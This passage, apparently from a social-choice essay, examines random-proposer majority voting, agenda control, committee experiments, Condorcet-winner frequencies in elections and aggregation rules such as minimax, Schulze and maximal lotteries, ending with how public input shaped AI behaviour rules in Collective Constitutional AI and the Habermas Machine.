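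VRP avoids this problem as long as each round's proposer is drawn at the start of that round, because nobody can make concessions in advance to an unknown last proposer. Bernheim and colleagues' results for random orders require people to learn who the last proposer is before the second-to-last proposal. A group could easily reveal this by accident, for example by having everyone propose exactly once, in random order. Once the second-to-last proposer is known, everyone can tell who is left. For such a final phase with at least three people, in a group of *n* members with one project each, Bernheim and colleagues find that the last proposer gets only their own project built with probability at least (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 60 percent for five members and 98 percent for 101. Letting the same person be drawn more than once looks less fair, but it keeps the last proposer unknown.

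### One proposer in every round

The chair who wanted 40 million more for roads and 20 million less for parks could not get this budget past sophisticated members if he or she had to announce every proposal in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and cannot promise anything about future proposals. The chair makes every proposal but does not vote, the number of rounds is known, and only the last winner takes effect.

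They call a choice manipulable if, for every option other than the chair's favourite, there is another option that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. With enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite from every status quo if and only if the choice is manipulable.

One of their examples has four options. The chair ranks them W, X, Y, Z, and the status quo is Z. The voters' rankings are:

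| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Z | X | Y |
| Second choice | W | Y | Z |
| Third choice | X | Z | W |
| Fourth choice | Y | W | X |

All three voters prefer Z to W, yet with three rounds the chair gets W. In the last round, the chair can get a majority to replace Z with Y, Y with X, or X with W. So with two rounds left, a status quo of Z leads to X and a status quo of Y leads to W. The chair starts by proposing Y against the status quo, Z. Voters 1 and 3 vote for Y because they prefer W to X. They would rather have Z than W, but the chair would replace Z later even if they voted to keep it.

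The chair's ability to manipulate the outcome depends crucially on the number of dimensions. On a line, the chair can't improve on any option between the median and their own ideal point, since every move the chair wants from there makes a majority worse off. In a plane, some options are also safe from the chair if the chair's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. On three or more dimensions with Euclidean preferences, the chair can manipulate practically every choice, provided only that no four ideal points, including the chair's, lie in one plane (on more than three dimensions, this must hold for any three dimensions taken together).

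Even if the voters all wanted nearly the same thing, a chair with a completely different ideal point would therefore get an outcome at that point, or very close to it, given enough rounds. Ali and colleagues point out that a chair facing a choice on one or two dimensions can gain by adding another issue, even one on which the status quo is already what the chair wants.

VRP removes this power because the chair's method works only if the same person, or people with the same aims, can make successive proposals. A well-organised faction might still get a few turns in a row. With 40 percent of the members, it would make all three proposals in a three-round vote 6.4 percent of the time.

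Both procedures depend on a known deadline. In VRP, knowing which round is last stops a proposer from gambling that the vote will end early. In Ali and colleagues' model, the deadline is why the chair is so powerful. Ali and colleagues cite related models without a deadline, where the chance to reconsider every decision severely limits the chair. A group that fixes the number of rounds therefore has particular reason to keep choosing proposers at random.

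### Bargaining with other endings

Most earlier work on random proposers in several dimensions uses different rules about when a decision takes effect. Cho and Duggan report that in Banks and Duggan's bargaining game, which ends when a proposal passes, stationary equilibrium outcomes approach the core as members become more patient. This prediction is useful only if a core exists.

The committee of three has no Condorcet winner, and patience does not bring it to the centre. Suppose its members are perfectly patient, their ideal points form an exactly equilateral triangle, and each proposer picks a partner by coin toss. In one stationary equilibrium, every proposer names the point a third of the way from their own ideal point to the partner's. If member 1 proposes to member 3, that point is the budget (−5, −9), which is 10 from member 1 and 20 from member 3. Member 3's squared loss is 400.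 Refusing would give member 3 the same expected squared loss in the next lottery, because 400 is also the average over the three roles of proposer, partner and excluded member. The outcome is always on an edge of the triangle, as in the last round of VRP, and the average loss is slightly higher than if that round starts at the centre.

In other models, the winner of each period takes effect for that period and becomes the next status quo. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) reviews two results from such models. Baron (1996) found that outcomes on a line converge to the median. Baron and Herron studied three members with Euclidean preferences in a plane over a finite number of periods, and solved the model numerically because it was too irregular to solve by hand. Decisions were more central when members cared more about the future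 and when there were more periods. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about VRP, where members get no payoffs from the earlier rounds and extra rounds would not stop the last proposer from leaving the centre.

Kalandrakis studied the same kind of game with three members who divide a new sum of money in each period, and found the opposite of moderation. Suppose the current division is 70, 30 and 0. If the lottery draws member 1 or member 2, the proposer takes all 100 with the support of member 3. If it draws member 3, he offers member 2 the same 30 and takes the other 70. So each period has a two-thirds chance of ending with one member holding everything. After that, whoever the lottery draws takes everything, with the vote of another member who has nothing to lose.

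Members agree to this because each of them may be the next proposer, and a proposer can win the vote of someone who has nothing by offering little. In the equilibrium Kalandrakis describes, the group reaches this state in at most two and a half periods on average, regardless of the first division or how patient the members are.

VRP would not protect the losing members here either. If three members care only about their own shares and enter the last round with an equal split, the last proposer keeps two-thirds, gives one member a third and leaves the other with nothing. If one member holds everything when that round begins, the last proposer ends up with all of it.

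## What committees and ballots show

The models so far assume that members understand the procedure and care only about how far the outcome is from their ideal point. Nobody seems to have tested these assumptions in a published experiment on VRP. The closest evidence comes from laboratory committees that used other rules, and from ranked ballots, which record the preferences of large groups but not what their members would propose.

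### Committees of five

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) had committees of five choose a point in a plane and paid each member according to the point chosen. Members could not tell each other how much money they stood to make, which made side deals difficult. Fiorina and Plott compared the outcomes with the predictions of at least 13 models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When there was a Condorcet winner, it was consistently the best predictor of the outcomes. When there was none, the outcomes still varied much less than the chaos theorems might suggest.

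With five members, an unbeaten point is normally someone's ideal point, so these committees had a member with an obvious reason to propose it. VRP depends on people in a large group proposing a median that may be nobody's favourite, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether they would.

Two other findings matter for any group that wants to copy the procedure. Committees behaved considerably differently when the stakes were low, as they are in most online votes. Also, a proposal can keep winning without being the Condorcet winner. In 17 of the 40 committees in the first series, some proposal beat at least five others but did not become the final decision. An earlier experiment by Halfpenny and Taylor had stopped as soon as a proposal beat five rivals. Fiorina and Plott note that this rule would have changed those 17 outcomes, assuming that members had behaved the same way under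 it. A status quo that would lose to one in ten likely challengers still has a 59 percent chance of surviving five random challenges.

### Committees that miss the Condorcet winner

Later experiments were less favourable. McKelvey and Ordeshook report that committees in their vote-trading experiments chose the Condorcet winner less than half the time. They also cite experiments by Isaac and Plott in which committees choosing from a short list of options failed to adopt the Condorcet winner under a procedure that gave the chair special control. They conclude that the existence of a Condorcet winner does not by itself determine what a committee chooses.

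*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's preference arrangements, but had each committee make several decisions in succession. Outcomes moved away from the Condorcet winner as the experiment went on. Committees did not behave noticeably differently in the arrangement without a Condorcet winner.

If losses are squared distances, no majority can gain by having members take turns at getting what they want. The average of the outcomes is a point in the plane, and a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to it. Varying the outcome around that average only adds to everyone's loss. So either the payoffs had a different shape, or members made mistakes or cared about something other than their own payoff.

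Fairness is an obvious possible explanation. Fiorina and Plott noticed members on the fringe asking the others to move the outcome towards them. This looked fair to many subjects because they wrongly assumed that everyone's payoffs were the same. But when the three more central members gave in, the fringe members earned significantly more than the central members did.

### The uncovered set

If outcomes cluster even without a Condorcet winner, the usual view is that they do so in the uncovered set, which consists of the options that no other option covers. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats (Miller 2006). A Condorcet winner covers everything else, so if there is one, it is the only option in the set. In the cycle among A, B and C, no option covers another, so all three are in the set.

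In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) reexamined how members' preferences relate to outcomes in the classic committee experiments. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, also by Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, reports new experiments, some with five players on computers and some with 35 players on paper. Outcomes in these experiments were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and when shifts in preferences moved the set, outcomes moved with it. But outcomes were not necessarily stable within the set, since majorities could still replace one uncovered option with another.

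An outcome in the uncovered set is stronger evidence when the set is small. The bound on options that the status quo does not cover, which limited the chair with a fixed agenda, implies that every uncovered option is within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. For the roads and parks committee, that distance is about 35, so the bound includes the members' whole triangle and rules out none of the compromises. For ideal points spread evenly over a square, a typical yolk limits the set to at most 22 percent of the square with 25 voters and about 1.5 percent with 1,000. An outcome in the uncovered set is therefore much stronger evidence in a large group than in a very small one.

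Fairness is a rival explanation. A paper described in the University of Cologne's *new article in journal of experimental political science* argues that tests of the uncovered set wrongly assume that members are purely selfish. Its experiments varied the fairness of the available outcomes without moving the uncovered set, and its author interprets the results as evidence that fairness matters. If so, committees may have looked moderate partly because moderate outcomes tend to be fair, and not because members were thinking several votes ahead. VRP might then work better than its model predicts when the median looks fair, and worse when it doesn't.

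### A flying club and its agenda

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine describe a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Both men belonged to the club and had preferences about the fleet. They argue that in some circumstances, controlling the agenda alone is enough to control a group's decision. Their laboratory experiments indicated that the club's decision was not an accident.

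The club's members voted between sets of options, which makes an agenda more powerful. In the earlier example, D is the Condorcet winner and everyone's second choice. Suppose the first vote is between {A, B} and {C, D}, and everyone votes for the set that contains their favourite. Voters 1 and 2 choose {A, B}, which eliminates D before it has faced another option on its own. A then beats B. This can't happen in VRP if voters are sincere, because every vote is between two single options.

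It isn't clear how far Plott and Levine's result extends. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) says that the agenda clearly matters when committee members can hardly talk to each other, but that the full range of circumstances in which it matters is unknown. Talking doesn't necessarily protect a committee from the agenda's influence. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in favour of early proposals, even when a chair chose the order for personal advantage. They did little to punish such chairs, who returned favours more often than other members did. None of the earlier models includes returning favours as a reason to vote against one's own preference.

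### How often ballots have a Condorcet winner

Ranked ballots show how every voter would choose between any two candidates, if voters rank enough of them. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in four large collections.

| Collection | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
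| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

In many elections, one candidate is the first choice of a majority and is therefore automatically the Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin (2025) cite counts that exclude these elections. Among 185 US elections without a first-choice majority, 183 had a Condorcet winner, as did 154 of 155 in New South Wales. Todd and Volić, whose data come from the same researcher, count no exceptions in Australia; the difference is a single mayoral race. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found a cycle in only one.

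The online polls are the outlier, probably in large part because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. In small polls, ties can prevent any option from beating all the others. According to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83 percent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8 percent of those with at least 300. But people may use large polls for different kinds of questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

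Like the Liberals in the example with three British parties, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner in Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House but had the fewest first choices of the three candidates. If randomly drawn voters had proposed their favourites, each would have had less than a one-in-three chance of proposing Begich.

### Why elections rarely have cycles

The small number of candidates only partly explains why Condorcet winners are so common in these data. If voters in a very large electorate ranked five candidates at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time. The US elections averaged five candidates, yet only two of the 538 had no Condorcet winner.

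The main reason is probably that one political dimension dominates. In Alaska, the candidates from right to left were Sarah Palin, the less extreme Republican Begich, and the Democrat Mary Peltola. Only rankings with Begich last violate single-peakedness on this line. Foley and Maskin report that 2 percent of ballots came from Palin supporters who ranked Begich last, and 2.5 percent from Peltola supporters who did so.

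If few voters rank the middle option last, a cycle is possible only when two of its three majorities are narrow. Suppose B is between A and C, everyone ranks all three, and a share *v* of voters put B last. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, anyone who supports both A over B and C over A must rank them C, A, B. At most a share *v* of voters can have that ranking, so those two majorities can add up to at most 1 + *v*. The same argument works for the opposite cycle. With *v* at 4.5 percent, the two majorities could average no more than about 52 percent.

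The cycle in the 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2 fits this pattern. About 10,000 people voted. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If 10,000 people voted by tossing a coin, the margin would be larger than 73 almost half of the time. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) makes the general point that a cycle in the votes cast on election day might not exist among all the votes people could have cast at nearby times.

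A Condorcet winner with a narrow majority over a challenger can also lose by chance if different people vote in each round of a sequential procedure. Suppose 51 percent of a large population prefer it to the challenger, and 1,000 random members vote in each round. The challenger will win or tie about 27 percent of the time. Fixing the list of voters before the first round would remove this risk, as long as they all keep voting.

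### Few candidates and many options

Elections can have a Condorcet winner even if voters care about several dimensions, because the candidates are usually far apart. A candidate who is closer to the yolk's centre than a rival by twice the yolk's radius will beat that rival, at least when the number of voters is odd. For about 1,000 voters spread evenly over a square with sides of 10 units, that margin is about 0.35 units. If five candidates are spread over the same square at random, the most central one is on average about 1 unit closer to the centre than the next. With 1,000 candidates, the average gap is only about 0.08 units. So a large electorate will usually have a Condorcet winner among five candidates, but a winner is not assured among a long list of detailed options.

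In the simulations in *Minimax is the best electoral system after all*, with ten candidates and normally distributed opinions, cycles practically disappear once there are 10,000 voters. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) reports that cycles become more likely as voters make larger errors.

A short ballot can also produce a Condorcet winner that would lose to options left off the ballot. Suppose the roads and parks committee ranked only last year's budget (0, 0) and the three members' ideal points. Last year's budget would beat each of the others by two votes to one, so the ballots would show a clear Condorcet winner. But 163 other budgets in whole millions would beat it, and none of them is on the ballot. Similarly, an election among a few candidates doesn't show whether voters would prefer a combination of policies that nobody ran on.

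*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) offers some evidence on longer lists of options. Boehmer and Schaar collected 7,582 sets of rankings from sources such as sports results, music charts and league tables, and drew samples with 15 options and 30 voters each. A "voter" here can be a week of tennis rankings or one lap of a race. In 86 percent of the samples, one option beat each of the others. But when the voters were twelve measures of the quality of life in cities, only 37 percent of the samples had such an option, which is about as low as for random rankings.

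The city rankings are probably a better warning than elections are for a group that must weigh many separate considerations at once. However, the rankings come from measures of city life rather than from people, whose views on different issues tend to be related.

A long list of options can contain cycles and still have a Condorcet winner, if the winner beats every option in those cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank options at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into separate small groups, each with the same fixed chance of forming a cycle. With three voters and 50 options, there are 16 groups of three, each with a 5.6 percent chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60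 percent.

Election data have two further limits. Foley and Maskin point out that none of the elections they cite used a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, and that a different rule might lead other candidates to run or voters to rank them differently. Parties and nomination rules also normally keep off the ballot any combination that would split an existing majority. Under VRP, anyone drawn could add an option, so proposers might look for such combinations.

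### Discussion before the vote

If elections are orderly because preferences are single-peaked, a group could try to make its preferences more single-peaked by discussing the issue first. People who disagree about what to do may come to agree on what the disagreement is about. For example, a committee might start by arguing about roads, parks and debt separately, and end up seeing the choice mainly as one between higher and lower spending.

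One measure of progress is the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. In the three-voter cycle among A, B and C, this share is two-thirds, because any line fits exactly two of the three rankings. For Alaska, the line from Palin to Peltola fits more than 95 percent of the ballots.

List, Luskin and colleagues tested this idea in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* (2013), using data from Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the issue in small groups with briefing materials and experts, and answers the survey again. Preferences were closer to single-peaked after the discussion than before. The shift was larger on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

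Both patterns make sense if discussion works by giving people a shared way of looking at an issue, since most people already have one on a well-known issue. The second pattern also makes it less likely that people changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the event, such as news coverage. However, people who deliberate well may differ from the rest in other ways.

Even a moderate increase in the share of single-peaked rankings would help. With three options, if discussion raised that share from 70 to 80 percent, two of the majorities in any cycle could average at most 60 percent instead of 65, so fewer patterns of opinion could produce a cycle. With many options and several dimensions, moving towards a common line would not usually create a Condorcet winner, but it could limit how far majorities can move the outcome on the dimension that matters most, as with the flattened triangle of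 the roads and parks committee.

A common line is hard to reach because people have to agree on which consideration matters most and where each option falls. Some may object that this leaves out what they care about. Discussion could also make a common line harder to reach by making people aware of dimensions they had ignored. Any discussion should probably take place before the first vote, since sequential votes are less reliable when people are still changing their minds between rounds.

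## What to choose when there is no Condorcet winner

Groups without a Condorcet winner, such as the roads and parks committee, still have to choose something. Social choice theorists have proposed several methods, and each gives up something different. A group can vote issue by issue, require a larger majority or bargain in pairs without a list of options. Completion rules, maximal lotteries and Condorcet winning sets need a fixed list of options and, normally, everyone's full ranking of them.

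### One issue at a time

The committee could ask each member to name an amount for roads and an amount for parks, and adopt the median of each, which gives (0, −9). The main advantage is that members have no reason to lie. For example, member 3 wants 15 million more for roads, and the median is 0. Naming 30 million would leave the median unchanged, and naming a cut would move it further from 15 million.

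Moulin showed in 1980 that on a line, any rule that nobody can manipulate, that treats all voters alike and that uses only their peaks must choose the median of those peaks and some points fixed in advance. Border and Jordan found in 1983 that on several dimensions, rules that nobody can manipulate and that respect unanimous wishes must settle each dimension separately, at least for a class of preferences that includes Euclidean ones. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved a similar result for grids of options in 1993.

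These results hold only if preferences are separable, meaning that what people want on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another. A member who wants a new park only if a road leads to it would have to guess the roads budget before naming an amount for parks.

A group could also run VRP once for each issue. Squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squared distances on the separate issues, so proposers would have the same incentives in each vote as on a line.

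One drawback is that the winning package may suit nobody. Conitzer and Xia, in *Paradoxes of Multiple Elections*, describe three voters who each want a different two of three measures. All three measures pass, although nobody voted for that package. Suppose instead that each measure is a budget and the voters' ideal points are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The medians are (1, 1, 1), which is a distance of 1 from each ideal point. All three voters would prefer (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is only 0.82 away.

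The result also depends on how the decision is divided into issues. Suppose the committee votes on total spending and on the difference, roads minus parks. The members' ideal totals are −24, 17 and 6, and their ideal differences are −6, −17 and 24. The median total is 6 and the median difference is −6, which gives (0, 6). The parks budget is 15 million higher than when the committee voted on roads and parks separately, though nobody's preferences have changed.

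Voting on the issues in sequence can make the outcome worse if voters look ahead. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, study voters who know each other's preferences over packages of yes-or-no issues. With ten issues and at least 201 voters, the group can end up with a package that is worse for every voter than 969 of the other 1,023. Changing the order of the issues doesn't always help.

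### A higher threshold

A group could instead require more than a simple majority to replace the status quo. Caplin and Nalebuff showed in 1988, and under weaker conditions in 1991, that requiring 64 percent prevents cycles on any number of dimensions for certain distributions of opinion. With Euclidean preferences, a log-concave density of ideal points is sufficient, meaning that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. Bell-shaped distributions, exponential distributions and uniform distributions over a convex region all meet this condition, but a distribution with two separate camps does not.

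The result holds because, for such distributions, if a straight line divides the plane, the side without the mean ideal point contains at most 1 − 1/*e* of the voters, or about 63.2 percent. Suppose a proposal *y* gets 64 percent against the status quo *x*. Its supporters all lie on *y*'s side of the line halfway between the two, so the mean must lie there too. Every successful proposal is therefore closer to the mean than the option it replaces. This rules out cycles, and nothing can replace the mean.

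In the earlier example with exponentially distributed budgets, the mean is (1, 1). About 63.2 percent of people want to spend less than 1 on roads, so a small cut in road spending would pass easily under simple majority rule and just fail under the 64 percent rule.

The drawback is that a higher threshold makes many other options unbeatable too. In this example, the pair of medians, about (0.69, 0.69), is also unbeatable, because no proposal can get more than about 60 percent against it. If ideal points are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, any status quo within about 0.22 of the centre is unbeatable. In VRP, a higher threshold would again give proposers an unbeatable option to propose, but presumably they would look for one on their own side.

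The 64 percent rule doesn't help the committee of three, because two of its three members already make up 66.7 percent. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) shows that two-thirds is the worst case in a plane with straight-line distance. However the voters are spread, and even if the group has to choose from a fixed list, there is an option that no rival can beat with more than two-thirds of the vote. On *d* dimensions, the corresponding share is *d*/(*d* + 1), so on ten dimensions a group might need a threshold above 90 percent.

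Without any conditions on preferences, no majority threshold short of unanimity guarantees an option that cannot be defeated. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) reproduces a larger version of the three-voter cycle, with six voters and six options. Whichever option the group chooses, there is another that five of the six voters prefer.

### Bargaining in pairs

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) replaces both the proposer and the vote with negotiation between two members, drawn at random in each round. If they agree on an alternative to the status quo, it becomes the next status quo; otherwise the old one stays. The model assumes that they pick the option that maximises the product of their gains over the status quo.

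On a line, or on a grid with city-block distance, this deal is the median of the two ideal points and the status quo on each issue. For a yes-or-no rule, the pair decides if both agree and leaves the rule as it is if they don't. Fain and colleagues prove that the expected total distance from everyone's ideal points is eventually at most 1.208 times the smallest possible total. It falls below 1.22 times that minimum within nine rounds, which require a sample of at most 20 people, however large the group is. If members report their ideal points and a platform computes the deal, honest reporting is an equilibrium.

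In the earlier example with five members and three rules, each rule has three supporters. If the lottery can draw the same person twice, the chance that a random pair both want a given rule is 0.36, and the chance that both oppose it is 0.16. In the long run, the rule is therefore in force with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. The expected total number of disagreements is about 6.9, compared with 6 for the package with all three rules.

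That example also contradicts a side remark in the paper, that a Condorcet winner always exists on graphs of this kind.

When there is a Condorcet winner, pairwise deliberation doesn't settle on it, because the next pair can always move away from it. If peaks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the outcome is on average about 0.15 from the median, regardless of the number of rounds. Majority votes with proposers who name their own peaks get closer than that after three rounds, but the whole group has to vote each time, whereas deliberation needs only two people.

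In more general spaces, Fain and colleagues can only guarantee that the expected total distance is at most three times the smallest possible one.

### Comparing every pair

If everybody ranks a fixed list of options, a completion rule can compare all the pairs at once. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most pairwise votes. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Schulze's rule also counts indirect victories, through chains in which each option beats the next. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. An option wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. All three rules pick the Condorcet winner if there is one.

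An example from Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, shows how they differ. Of 900 voters, 375 rank four options P, Q, R, S; 300 rank them R, P, Q, S; and 225 rank them S, Q, R, P. The table shows by how many votes the option in each row wins or loses. (The paper prints these margins a third too small, which doesn't affect its results.)

| | P | Q | R | S | Wins | Worst defeat |
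| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | | +450 | −150 | +450 | 2 | 150 |
| Q | −450 | | +300 | +450 | 2 | 450 |
| R | +150 | −300 | | +450 | 2 | 300 |
| S | −450 | −450 | −450 | | 0 | 450 |

P beats Q by 450 votes, Q beats R by 300, and R beats P by 150. Copeland's rule leaves these three tied with two wins each. Minimax chooses P, whose only defeat is by 150 votes. Schulze's rule also chooses P, because P's chain to R through Q has a strength of 300, which is greater than R's direct win of 150, and P's direct win over Q is stronger than Q's chain back through R, which has a strength of 150.

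Minimax is closely related to raising the threshold for defeating an option. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes minimax as picking the option that can guarantee the largest share of the vote against any rival. With a 60 percent threshold, P is unbeatable because R gets only 58.3 percent against it. Q and R can still be beaten, with 75 percent voting against Q and 66.7 percent against R.

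But minimax can choose an option that loses every pairwise vote. Suppose 425 of the 900 voters moved S to the top of their ranking and the other 475 put it last. S would then lose to every other option by 50 votes, and minimax would choose it because 50 is less than 150. Schulze's rule would still choose P, since S beats no other option and so has no chain to any of them.

All these rules need a lot of information, since the 25,921 budgets on the committee's grid form about 336 million pairs. A computer could work out the votes from the members' ideal points, but only if it knew how the members measure distance. Even then, minimax wouldn't help the committee much. If every point in the plane is available, each budget inside the triangle loses to some other point by two votes to one, but to none by three to zero, so all these budgets tie. Copeland's rule on the grid would do better and choose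 a budget near the middle, because fewer options beat it.

Voting issue by issue is an easy but unreliable substitute for such rules. With yes-or-no issues, each added issue doubles the number of packages, but Conitzer and Xia's worst-case results imply that the number the winning package is sure to beat grows only in proportion to the number of issues.

### A lottery over the options

In the cycle among A, B and C, the three options are in identical positions. Any rule that names one of them is therefore arbitrary, but a lottery need not be. We can compare a lottery with a rival option by averaging the majority margin of each option in the lottery against the rival, weighted by the option's probability. A lottery is maximal if this average is not negative against any rival option, which means it can't lose on average to another lottery either. At least one maximal lottery always exists,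 because it is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick an option and the payoff is the majority margin.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities that the lottery draws A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by one vote. Against A, the lottery gains when it draws C and loses when it draws B, so *c* must be at least *b*. Against B, *a* must be at least *c*, and against C, *b* must be at least *a*. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one-third.

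When the margins differ, each option in a three-way cycle gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the probabilities are 1/3 for P, 1/6 for Q, 1/2 for R and 0 for S. R is the most likely winner, whereas minimax and Schulze choose P. R is a safer choice than it looks because it loses only to Q, and Q is a bad choice given its large loss to P.

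Brandl and Brandt list several guarantees. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and an option that loses to all others gets 0. Adding near-copies of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, and no group of voters gains by not voting. But voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. The group must also accept the option drawn, even though in a cycle a majority will always prefer another one.

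"Maximal" refers to average majority margins, not to how much voters like a lottery. In the earlier example where D was everybody's second choice, two of the three voters preferred an equal chance of A, C or D to getting D for certain. The maximal lottery is still D with probability 1, because D beats every other option.

Computing a maximal lottery normally requires everyone's rankings, but Brandl and Brandt show that a group can approach one through repeated choices between two options. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option from a fixed list. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, and the option they prefer becomes the decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and returns both balls. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and few random labels, the share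 of rounds that each option wins approaches its probability in the maximal lottery.

In one simulation with 900 voters, 50 balls and a Condorcet winner among three options, at least 90 percent of the balls carried the winner's label in all but three rounds from round 177 on. Only 160 voters had made a choice by round 177. A simulation of a three-way cycle used 5,000 balls and ran for 500,000 rounds. The urn is therefore better suited to a group that makes the same decision repeatedly than to one that has to set a single budget.

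If the whole group votes in each round instead, the size of a majority no longer matters. P, Q and R would then each win about a third of the time.

### A small set of options

Sometimes a group can adopt several options, or at least present several as its answer. A set of options is a Condorcet winning set if no majority prefers an outside option to every member of the set. In the cycle among A, B and C, any two options form such a set. For example, A and B do because only voter 3 prefers C to both.

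Two options are not always enough, but Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that six are, however many voters or options there are. Song, Nguyen and Lin lowered this to five in *A few good choices* (2025), and Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang give a short proof of the five-option result in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026).

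It starts from a lottery over the options and a number *t* between 0 and 1. For a suitable lottery, whichever option we pick, at most a share 1 − *t* of the voters prefer it to a random draw with probability above *t*. Call these voters its fans. Now draw *k* options from the lottery. For any one voter, each draw has a chance of at least 1 − *t* of being so good that the voter is a fan of anything they like even better. The chance that all *k* draws miss is at most *t*^*k*, so some set of *k* options misses at most that share of the voters. Voters who prefer an outside option to the whole set must either be its fans or be among those the set misses. Their share is therefore at most

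1 − *t* + *t*^*k*.

With *k* = 5 and *t* = 2/3, this is about 46.5 percent, which is not a majority. With *k* = 4, even the best choice of *t* gives 52.8 percent, so the proof narrowly fails.

Nobody knows whether three or four options always suffice. Zilberstein and colleagues have shown by computer that three suffice if there are fewer than nine options in total. De Azevedo and Hennebelle prove that four suffice in a plane with straight-line distance. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* first gave a limit of three for city-block distance, the figure mentioned earlier, but de Azevedo and Hennebelle note that it has been corrected to four. Three are enough with city-block distance if the options are the voters' own ideal points.

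When voters rank a huge number of options at random, a good set is much easier to find than a good single option. Lin and colleagues find that, if the group has a fixed and sufficiently large size, any single option will very probably face a rival that all voters, or all but one, prefer. Yet there will very probably be a set of three options such that, for any given rival, nearly two-thirds of the voters prefer some member of the set to that rival.

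The guarantee is weak, however, because it depends only on each voter's favourite option in the set. For the roads and parks committee, the ideal points of members 1 and 2 form a Condorcet winning set, since neither member prefers any other budget to both points. But the committee can adopt only one budget, and each of these loses to last year's budget by two votes to one.

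## What follows for public input on AI behaviour

Companies that build AI systems write rules for how their models should behave, and they can choose from a practically unlimited number of texts. Since people disagree about these rules, some companies have begun to ask the public. None of them seems to have tried VRP, but each has had to decide who writes the options, what people compare, and how to turn their judgements into a decision.

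### How organisers collect public views

In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, members of the public used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and rate those of others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the organisers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language, and trained a language model to follow it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) notes that Polis favours statements with high approval in every cluster of users. A statement with such broad approval need not be the one that would beat every other in a pairwise vote.

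The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, helps a group write a joint statement. A language model writes 16 statements based on the members' opinions, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and Schulze's rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. After four such runs, the members rank the four winners themselves, and Schulze's rule picks the group's statement. If one of the four beats the other three in pairwise votes, it is chosen, but predicted votes have already eliminated 60 other statements. In Tessler and colleagues' tests, groups that used the machine moved towards a common position.

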